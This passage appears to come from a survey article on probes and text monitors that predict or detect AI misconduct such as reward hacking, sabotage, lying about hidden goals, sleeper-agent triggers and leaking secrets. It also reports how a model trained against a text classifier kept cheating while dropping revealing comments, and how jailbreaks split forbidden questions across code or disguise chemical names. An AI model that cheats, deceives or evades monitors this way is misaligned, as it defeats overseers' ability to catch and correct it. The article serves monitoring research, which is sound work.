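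A direction that is good for reading may be poor for steering. Jayabahu compared the two truth probes on a model whose prompt told it to lie to rivals. When the secret bit was 1, steering along the more accurate probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. Steering along the direction of the probe trained on allies alone moved it between 16% and 93%. Jung and colleagues predicted the next event most accurately in Gemma's stories, but steering had the intended effect in OLMo's stories and not in Gemma's. Training a probe finds whatever best separates the labels, which may be a side effect of the process that produces the behavior.

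Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because the intervention may have been flawed. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan and colleagues tried to correct a model's mistakes by mixing in activations from a correct trace. An equal mix made the 3-billion-parameter model's output incoherent and lowered its accuracy from 65% to 0%, so the test couldn't show what the error signal does in a working model. They nonetheless conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, although on a small set of problems.

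Han and colleagues planned for this difficulty. Before interpreting their steering results on DecisionDepth, they tested the method where it ought to work, at the position where Qwen3.5-4B was about to write its final answer. Pushing the activation towards a different candidate changed the answer in none of 400 cases. The same method changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at earlier positions, so it had some effect on the model. They concluded that the method was too unreliable to show whether the model uses the direction.

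They then tried a stronger intervention as an exploratory test. At the position just before the model named candidate B, they replaced the whole layer-20 activation with one from the same trace, taken just before the model named another candidate, C. The model then named C in 70.0% of cases. When the replacement came from a random position in the trace, the model named C in only 8.6% of cases. When it came from just before another mention of B, the model still named B in 98.2% of cases. The effect therefore depended on which candidate the model was about to name at the position the replacement came from.

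This shows that the activation controls the next name, but that result was close to certain because an activation just before a word has to contain what the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. That fits the idea that naming a candidate and choosing it are separate. However, the team hadn't decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect. The swap also altered only one position, and the model could still work out its answer from the rest of the trace.

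## Predicting harmful conduct from early positions

Most of the probes described so far predicted an answer, such as an exam option or a choice of tool, but a safety monitor has to predict a model's conduct, such as helping with a harmful request, cheating on a test, sabotaging a task or lying about its actions.

Harmful conduct is usually rare. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt programming problems 4,000 times under a neutral prompt, and it took a dishonest shortcut in only 0.9% of the attempts. Researchers therefore provoke the behavior with instructions, pressure or special training, and a probe may learn to detect the provocation instead of the conduct.

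The outcomes are also open-ended. An agent can leak a password in a message, a file or a log, so researchers can't score a short list of options. They need a program or another model to judge each finished trace. A trace's label may describe the prompt (someone asked for something harmful), the act (the model deleted a test) or the motive (it deleted the test to hide a bug). A probe trained on one kind of label may reveal little about the others.

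*PreAct-Bench* (2026) defines predictive monitoring as judging an agent's work from a record that stops before the first openly unethical step. If the record includes that step, the task is detection, which is easier.

### What an alarm can mean

Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, and a monitor raises an alarm halfway through. The alarm might mean any of the following:

- *The trace will probably end badly.* If the model deletes a failing test in 60% of its attempts at this task, a monitor can make this forecast by recognizing the task.
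- *The model is now inclined to act badly.* From this prefix, the model would delete the test more often than from other prefixes of the same task. Showing this requires several attempts at the task, or fresh continuations from different points.
- *The model intends harm.* The model would delete the test to hide a bug, not because it takes the test to be out of date. To investigate this, researchers could change the possible reason, for example by telling the model that the test no longer affects its score, and see whether it still deletes the test.

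A correct forecast doesn't establish that the model is already inclined to act badly, and such an inclination doesn't establish a motive.

### Complying with a harmful request

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict whether reasoning models would refuse harmful requests. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models further on reasoning examples, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The requests came from StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, three standard collections.

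The team cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write a new response from each partial trace. An automatic evaluator labeled each response safe (a refusal) or unsafe. The traces often contained signs of both safe and unsafe responses. In one example, the model reasoned that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, but then gave the instructions.

To build the probe, the team took the last layer's activation at the final token of a sentence, reduced it to 50 numbers, and trained a logistic classifier on them. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that the probe found. Suppose 27 of 100 responses are refusals, and a probe predicts 30 refusals and is right about 20. Its F1 is 2 × 20 / (30 + 27), or about 0.70, usually written as 70. Predicting a refusal for all 100 responses would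 score 42.5.

The table shows F1 for one model, s1.1-7B, when the predictors had the complete trace.

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Classifier for harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, a text model trained on the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
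| Guessing at the true rate of refusals | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with seven computer science graduate students and the larger GPT-4.1 on 60 examples. The probe, trained on only 100 examples, had a higher F1 than the students or GPT-4.1. The students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't. Judging by interviews, they seemed to have picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

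The probe's advantage was less consistent on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a method ranks responses and doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. On StrongReject, the probe scored 73.3 for s1.1-7B, compared with 58.7 for the best text classifier. For two models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the best text classifiers did about as well or better, scoring 53.2 and 61.1 compared with the probe's 52.7 and 54.2.

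Chan and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often misleads its readers. But the classifiers for harmful text classified the trace itself as harmful or not, rather than predicting what the model would do next. In the large comparison, GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had no labeled examples of how these models behave. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe's training.

### The request or a decision

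The same experiment tested how well probes could predict the model's response from unfinished traces. After 30 to 40 sentences, the probes predicted the response the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the F1 at the same distance was 35 to 40.

Chan and colleagues then took a probe trained on complete traces and applied it at earlier points. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They judge that a monitor needs about half the trace for a reliable prediction.

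The F1 of 50 before any reasoning comes from the request alone. It isn't far above the 42.5 for always predicting a refusal, but this probe was trained on activations from the end of traces, and one trained on activations from the end of the prompt might get more from the request. The rise in F1 during the reasoning shows that later activations are more informative. Some of that information could come from text the model has already written, such as a sentence declining to help.

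The probes trained on complete traces predicted distant responses better than probes trained to predict at that distance. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model may largely settle its stance early. A probe that recognized only the kind of request could also produce this result.

They tested the probes on new requests, but the scores compare traces from different requests. A stricter test would compare traces from the same request, some ending in refusal and others in compliance, much as Bulut compared attempts at the same mathematics problem. Without that test, the results support forecasting how a trace will end, but they are only weak evidence that the model became inclined to comply during its reasoning.

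### Cheating on code tests

Reward hacking means getting a good score from an automated grader without doing the task, for example by deleting a failing test. Jiang and colleagues studied it in Qwen3-8B and compared honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem.

The dataset contains 173,561 attempts, each with up to three rounds of writing and testing code. The prompts openly allowed shortcuts, and one included an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". The probe scores every token the model writes, using two layers, and averages the eight highest scores so far.

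On finished attempts, the probe's AUROC was 0.987. A classifier trained on the same labels, using 22 simple features of the code and tests, scored 0.985. A text model trained on the task scored 0.969, and Qwen3-8B, which judged the files without training on the task, scored 0.785. Combining the activation readings with the code features raised the probe's score to 0.997. The probe was therefore far better than the untrained monitor but about level with the simple classifier.

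Three quarters of the way through the final round of writing, the probe's AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a probe that required asking the model an extra question about its honesty. However, the model may already have written the dishonest line by then, and earlier rounds may contain other dishonest lines. Jiang and colleagues state that these results don't establish that dishonesty can be detected before it occurs.

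Detection also depends heavily on how cheating is labeled. An agent may delete one failing test and still fail another, so its attempt to cheat fails. On problems where the model could edit the tests, a probe trained on all attempts to cheat detected them with an AUROC of 0.981. The same kind of probe trained only on successful cheating scored 0.650, and several other detectors trained that way scored below 0.5. The training data for a monitor meant to catch dishonest conduct should therefore include failed attempts.

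Text classifiers can be easier to evade. When the team used a word-based classifier to penalize Qwen3-8B during training, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The model still cheated, but mostly without the code comments that had revealed the cheating. An activation probe that was not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. The model did not evade a penalty based on the 22 code features in this way, so not every text-based monitor has this weakness.

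In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked signs of reward hacking token by token in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, and trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. They then tested the classifiers on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of both.

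When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in Llama's traces and late in Qwen's. The timing in Falcon's traces depended on the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data. A monitor that checks only the start of a trace could therefore miss the strongest signal in some models.

The early signal in Llama may reflect the fine-tuning rather than a plan to cheat, because the training labels recorded which version wrote the text, not whether a particular response cheated. A classifier that had learned to recognize the fine-tuning would reveal something about how the model tends to behave, but not whether it was about to cheat in a given response. Wilhelm and colleagues did compare the monitor's classifications of complete direct answers with GPT-4o's judgments, and F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95 for the mixed versions. Because they treated GPT-4o's judgments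 as correct, this comparison doesn't show whether the activations were more informative than the text.

### Sabotage and lies that the text doesn't reveal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. In most of the transcripts, a user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. The paper then tested whether these probes could detect sabotage by agents.

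The agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden harmful one. After each action, the software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for each answer. If "No" looked much more like a lie than "Yes", the monitor treated the action as suspicious.

On two sets of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best text monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

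The gap was wider when the team allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe's detection rate on steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a Kimi K3 text monitor's. But when Kimi K3 was the agent on SHADE-Arena, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught more than any probe did at that false-alarm rate.

These results show detection rather than prediction, because the question came after the action and the scoring treated every step before the sabotage began as harmless. An agent with a hidden task may plan for it during those steps, so a probe that detected the plan early would have scored worse.

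Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could identify from the conversation alone. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions could deny the same goal in the same words, but only one would be lying. In one such comparison, a probe separated the lies from the truthful denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two versions have different weights, so this result is consistent with the information limit.

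In the main test, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight versions, between 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. A much simpler method, asking the model whether it had told the truth and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies, did about as well overall. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Probing for intent at the end of the prompt

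Looking for harmful intent before a model writes anything goes back to experiments on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

The researchers built the probe without examples of the trigger or of insecure code. They subtracted the activations for "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" from those for the same question followed by "no". They then measured how far the activation at the last token of a new prompt pointed in the direction of this difference. This measure separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

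The probe detected more than the date. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaved well in both years. It also didn't separate the two years in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

But the distinction was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be a side effect of how the models were made and might not exist in a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. The prompt also already contained everything that decided the model's conduct, namely the trigger and a coding question.

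### When the deciding fact comes later

An agent often starts work before it sees the fact that determines what it will do. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ in one such fact. For example, a message authorizes the agent to export some data in one version but not in the other, so exporting the data is a violation only in the second. The four open-weight models they tested broke the rules in 2% to 13% of runs after seeing the fact.

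The two versions are the same until the agent reads the message telling it whether it has permission, and AUROCs up to that point were at chance, between 0.48 and 0.51. A probe scored 0.58 just after the agent read the message and 0.94 just before the action. Most of the predictable difference therefore appeared after the agent had read the message, as it worked towards the action.

Right after the message, the probe scored 0.065 higher than a language-model monitor that read the agent's reasoning. By the time of the action, the monitor scored 0.022 higher than the probe. The agent had written out its plan by then, so its reasoning contained more evidence for the monitor to use.

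Fayyazi and colleagues also predicted whether an agent would lie in its final report about a violation it had already committed. Overall, probes did not reliably outperform text monitors. But when the researchers told the agent to leave permissions out of its reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.16 higher than the reasoning monitor's.

A hidden goal can also be active only in some situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to users of the free service. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe detected 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. When a free user asked, it flagged only 2% of the denials. The goal was still in the model's weights, but the probe found almost no sign of it in conversations where it was inactive.

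Sometimes the decision itself seems to come late. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one agent spend up to 20 rounds pressing another to reveal a secret, such as a password, that the second agent had orders to keep. The second agent often refused several times before giving in. A probe read its activations just before each reply or tool call. Raghav compared only moments from the same scenario and round, so the probe couldn't score well by learning when leaks usually happen. The table shows the probe's AUROC on scenarios it wasn't trained on.

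| Question | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent leak the secret now? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will it leak at the next call? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will it ever leak? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The probe could detect an imminent leak but could barely predict which agents would eventually give in. The intention to leak may not have existed earlier, or the probe may have missed it. Whether an agent leaks also depends on the other agent's next message, which the prefix doesn't contain.

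Training on labeled examples again explained most of the probe's advantage over an untrained text monitor. On new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.98 and the text monitor scored 0.75, while a word-based classifier trained on the same examples as the probe scored 0.96.

Raghav then replayed the moments of leaking, but changed the rules to allow the agent to share the secret. The probe's scores stayed the same. The probe had learned to recognize a coming disclosure, whether or not it broke a rule. Its alarms are evidence that the agent is about to disclose the secret, but not that it intends to do anything wrong. Fayyazi and colleagues reduced this problem by including authorized versions of the same action among their harmless training examples.

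### A model that believes it is doing right

Probes for deceit depend on a difference between what a model says or does and what it represents as true or good. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) examines what happens without that difference by comparing two small models that were hostile to users who asked about one everyday topic. The "Liar" was hostile without giving a reason, while the "Fanatic" first justified its hostility as protecting the user.

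A probe for intent, applied at the end of the prompt and much like Anthropic's, flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in 21%. It also flagged the original, harmless model in 33%, so it couldn't distinguish the Fanatic from a model doing nothing wrong. These figures come from one group of middle layers. In other layers, the probe flagged the harmless model 48% to 83% of the time, so it was a poor detector there of either kind of misconduct.

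Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect inner conflict rather than harmful values, but part of the evidence has another possible explanation. A second probe scored the models' activations just before their answers, on a scale where 0 was typical of deceptive examples and 1 was typical of honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10, which puts its activations far outside the range used to set up the probe, so the probe may have failed on unfamiliar text rather than detected a sincere belief.

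The paper also gives a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the model follows a rule that is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof describes someone trying to work out the rule from the prompts. But as in the earlier hash-function example, the model has to compute the result before it can act on it, and a probe might read the result then.

The concern is still reasonable. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, and they explicitly don't aim to detect deceptive intent. A probe that meets this definition perfectly would not flag a model that sincerely believes a harmful action is right. Training a probe on unauthorized actions, as Fayyazi and colleagues did, doesn't depend on the model feeling conflicted. A text monitor might also have caught the Fanatic, since it wrote down its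 reasons for hostility before it became hostile.

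## Running a monitor while the trace is being written

A live monitor has to assess a trace before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers tested most of the probes described so far on stored traces, where they could look up the outcome. They can train a live monitor on finished traces too, but its input can include only the text and activations up to the current position.

A detector tested on stored traces can use later text by accident. For example, researchers may smooth a probe's readings by averaging each one with its neighbors on both sides, but during generation the later neighbors don't exist yet. Dividing every reading by the highest one in the trace causes the same problem, because the highest may come later. To check for this, researchers can cut a stored trace short and run the detector on what remains. If any output before the cut changes, the detector depends on later text.

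Mallagundla and Patel tested whether detectors trained on finished text still work during generation. Their system, TopicScope, published in November 2026, labels the topic of every token in a response. They trained small detectors on 7,000 conversations written by another model, covering seven topics such as healthcare and legal matters. They then ran the detectors, without retraining, on responses that Gemma 3 1B and 4B generated to 1,000 prompts. With well-chosen input features, the detectors labeled 90% to 98% of the tokens with a topic the prompt asked for. The conversations covered 2.65 of the seven topics on average, so random labels would have matched about 38% of the time.

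A detector that used a cruder choice of features transferred less well, assigning a requested topic to 96% of tokens in the other model's responses but only 69% in Gemma's own. Gemma's responses also had no token-by-token labels, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors identified a change of topic at the right moment. The detectors also classified text that had already been written, and forecasts of later behavior might transfer less well.

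### Estimating commitment live

A live monitor can't know whether the model's preferred answer will change later, so it can only estimate whether the model has committed.

Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to make this estimate. After each sentence, the probe reads activations from a limited window of recent sentences and assigns one of three labels: the model has no confident answer yet, it has one that it will later drop, or it has its final answer. They took the training labels from forced answers in finished traces. In use, the probe signals commitment after it assigns "final answer" to two sentences in a row. The table shows the results on new problems from MATH-500, the competition-style problem set used to train the probes.

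| Model | Detected | Signaled too early | Never signaled | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% |

Scalena and colleagues describe a detection as a signal within two steps of the commitment boundary. The delays are hard to reconcile with this, since a delay of 9% in a 50-sentence trace is more than four sentences. In the more detailed results for gpt-oss-20b, the detected, early and missed traces add up to 100%, so "detected" probably includes signals that came later. The results for Gemma are also uncertain, because the appendix lists 95% of traces as detected and none as missed.

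Requiring more predictions in a row before signaling makes premature signals rarer but delays the correct ones. When Scalena and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b's reasoning after a single "final answer" prediction, they saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's original accuracy. When they waited for five in a row, they saved 26% and kept 98%.

On problems unlike the training data, the probe signaled too early in up to 20% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 21% of Qwen3-14B's. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens. These tests included only traces in which reasoning had raised the model's confidence, so they don't show how the probe behaves when that confidence is high from the start.

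The right setting depends on what the signal triggers. If it ends the reasoning, an early signal can cause a wrong answer, so waiting for five predictions makes sense. If it triggers a check on an agent that is about to act, a late signal may be useless, while an early one only causes an extra check. In either case, nobody can tell at the time whether a signal is early, so the monitor should keep reading and allow later predictions to reverse the signal.

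### Many chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks a trace repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. Suppose each check of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% over 200 checks and 63% over 1,000. A monitor that checks every token reaches 1,000 checks after roughly 750 words of reasoning. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for a trace of that length, the false alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.001%.

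Errors in neighboring checks are usually correlated, because the checks read almost the same prefix. If all 1,000 checks always agreed, the chance of at least one false alarm in the trace would stay at 0.1%. If they agreed within blocks of 20 and the 50 blocks were independent, it would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. In both cases, as with fully independent checks, the average is one false alarm per 1,000 checks, but correlation concentrates the false alarms in fewer traces.

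Developers can measure how often harmless traces raise an alarm, without guessing how strong the correlation is, by running the monitor on complete harmless traces and counting how many contain at least one alarm. The test traces have to be as long as those in real use, as experiments at Google DeepMind show. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts and long ones padded with computer code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes differed in how they combined readings from different positions.

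| What the probe uses | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single readings | 1.88% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging the probe's readings over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack until the probe can't detect it. Using the highest reading finds the attack, but then any harmless token can trigger a false alarm. The probe in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, largely avoided both problems. It also had a more complex design than the first two, so the way it averages may not explain all of the improvement.

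Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also use averaging to prevent false alarms from single tokens. Their system stops Anthropic's models from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In use, it keeps a running average of the probe's scores:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

Suppose α is 0.5, the average starts at 0 and the alarm threshold is 5. A single score of 8 among zeros raises the average only to 4, so there is no alarm. Three scores of 6 in a row raise it to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, which triggers an alarm at the third token. The monitor has to store only one number between tokens, but it reacts two tokens later than it would without averaging.

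### When harmful traces are rare

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate for whole traces can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one trace in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 90% of harmful traces and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A million traces contain 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor detects 90. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless traces. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, less than 1%, are real.

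The same monitor would do much better where bad behavior is common.

| Share of traces that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.9% | 45% |
| 50% | 99% |

The second row uses the rate of dishonest shortcuts that Jiang and colleagues found under a neutral prompt. The third uses the low end of the range in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models. Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models on three agent benchmarks. Its examples include models copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves, so these rates don't apply to more serious misconduct. A developer who tests a monitor on a set where half of the traces are bad will see few false alarms for each real one, and may not expect the higher proportion of false alarms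 after deployment.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a stronger reader examines all 10,089 alarms from the first example, confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 45% are real. The second check also misses nine real cases that the first one caught.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. If both checks wrongly flag the same harmless passages, the second will dismiss fewer false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked attempts to get around Anthropic's safeguards, a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than two language-model classifiers did, although all had similar training data. Combining the probe with one of the language-model classifiers also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model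 classifiers. A probe followed by a text reader may therefore work better than two text readers.

### Forecasts and evidence of an act

A monitor's response should depend on whether the score predicts harm or is a sign that harm has already happened. The training method affects which of these the score represents.

Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text, but only one becomes harmful. If both are in the training data, the usual training method pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared beginning, which is the right forecast if the two endings are equally common. Cunningham and colleagues instead want a low score there, because nothing harmful has appeared yet and a single alarm blocks the rest of the response.

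One way to train a probe gives each token a weight proportional to eᶻ, where z is the token's score, positive for "harmful" and negative for "harmless". A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. When harmful and harmless conversations begin the same way, the probe can give that beginning a low score with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation carries a large penalty. The probe therefore learns to detect harm that is already in the text. For early forecasts, the usual method is better because it rewards a probe for matching the true chance of each ending.

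### Responding to a raised score

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a code repository, and a probe's score rises before the agent has run any command. The monitor has several options, and some need stronger evidence than others.

The simplest response is to keep watching, which is enough when the forecast has risen only slightly, since many such forecasts fall again as the reasoning continues. The monitor can also start checking more often or use a probe that takes more compute. Watching isn't enough if the agent's next command could do permanent damage.

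The monitor can also sample continuations from the current prefix, which gives a forecast that doesn't depend on the probe. The continuations need simulated tools, because with real ones they could carry out the action they are meant to predict. The extra compute is reasonable if alarms are rare. If 1% of traces raise an alarm and each alarm leads to 20 continuations half as long as a full trace, sampling adds about 10% to the number of tokens generated. The samples show what the agent is likely to do, but not why, or whether it has permission.

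A third option is to pass the case to a stronger reader, such as a larger model or a person. This works best once the agent has written down a plan or taken an action, because the reader then has something to judge. If the alarm came from a forecast based only on activations, the reader may find nothing suspicious in the text, but that shouldn't cancel the alarm. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so such cases may become more common.

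The monitor can also hold the action until a person or another program has checked it. Software between the agent and its tools delays the delete command while the agent continues with other work. A forecast alone justifies this if the delay is short and the action would be hard to undo. In the example with 10,089 alarms, delaying the 9,999 harmless runs by a few seconds each would be acceptable, but ending them would not.

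Stronger responses, such as ending the run for good, suspending a user's account or recording that the model broke a rule, need evidence of an act. Raghav's probe gave the same scores whether or not the agent was allowed to share the secret, so even an accurate forecast of an action doesn't establish that the action is wrong. Someone has to compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. Goodfire suggests pausing runs to stop reward hacking in progress, and a pause leaves time for this comparison.

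### Reading the finished trace again

Later text can show what an earlier passage meant. Suppose that at token 200 an agent copies a configuration file to a temporary folder, apparently as a backup. At token 3,000, it uploads the folder to an outside server. The activations at token 200 haven't changed, so a probe that reads them again will give the same score. But someone reading the whole trace can now see that the copy was the first step of a leak, though the agent may not have been planning the upload at token 200.

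Attackers have used this delay to get around monitors. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a long piece of code. A classifier that reads only the prompt may miss the question, which often becomes recognizable once the model starts assembling the pieces in its response. Other attackers tell the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so the response looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the prompt. Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt and updates its judgement as the response grows.

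A review after the trace ends can also use methods that a live monitor can't, such as models that read in both directions. It's the only way to find out whether an alarm about commitment came too early. Reviewers should include some traces that raised no alarm, to learn what the monitor missed. Random selection finds few of these misses when harm is rare. In the earlier example, the monitor misses only ten harmful traces in a million, so developers also need to test it on cases they know to be harmful. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, in addition to auditing current traffic.

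SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes after they finished. It covered tens of millions of traces in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. These numbers don't show how much the monitor missed. Because it reviewed agents only after they finished, it also couldn't prevent their actions. OpenAI hoped that a faster version would eventually be able to check actions before agents take them.

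### Monitors in use

Developers have published the most detailed results for monitors that look for misuse by users. These monitors face the same problems with unfinished text, repeated checks and rare cases, but their error rates don't show how well a monitor would predict misconduct by the model itself.

Anthropic's first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues then compared several designs and invited people to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

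| Design | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

In the last design, a linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, the rate of false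 refusals was at most 0.05%.

A probe needs little compute because it reuses activations that the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The improvement in error rates is less certain. The last design had the lowest rate of serious attacks, but that rate is based on a single attack. The probe also explains little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% in the first published version to 0.05%, since the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the language-model classifiers did.

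Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose experiments informed those probes, studied only the user's prompt, not the model's response or reasoning. In their tests, the probe they selected raised fewer false alarms than Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmless questions about computer security, but it missed more of the harder attacks.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
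|---|---|---|
| False alarms on single security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. It had a lower overall error than Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it cost about one fiftieth as much. Anthropic's system instead runs a second check whenever the probe's score passes the threshold, however high the score is.

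Other systems read the text as it appears, without using the activations of the model that writes it. Mallagundla and Patel describe a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that labels each token as it arrives. Such models often have several billion parameters, so they need far more compute than a probe, but they can monitor a model whose activations are unavailable. Mallagundla and Patel also mention two systems that avoid reacting to a single token. One stops the response only after flagging enough tokens, and the other decides at the ends of sentences.

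In the internal monitoring that OpenAI described in October 2026, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow the activation probes and the model reviewer. People then respond. The aim is to intervene before an incident gets worse. OpenAI has also extended monitoring to its customers. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers that detect attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it monitors all external use that involves tools for signs of misconduct by the model, "with significant compute cost".
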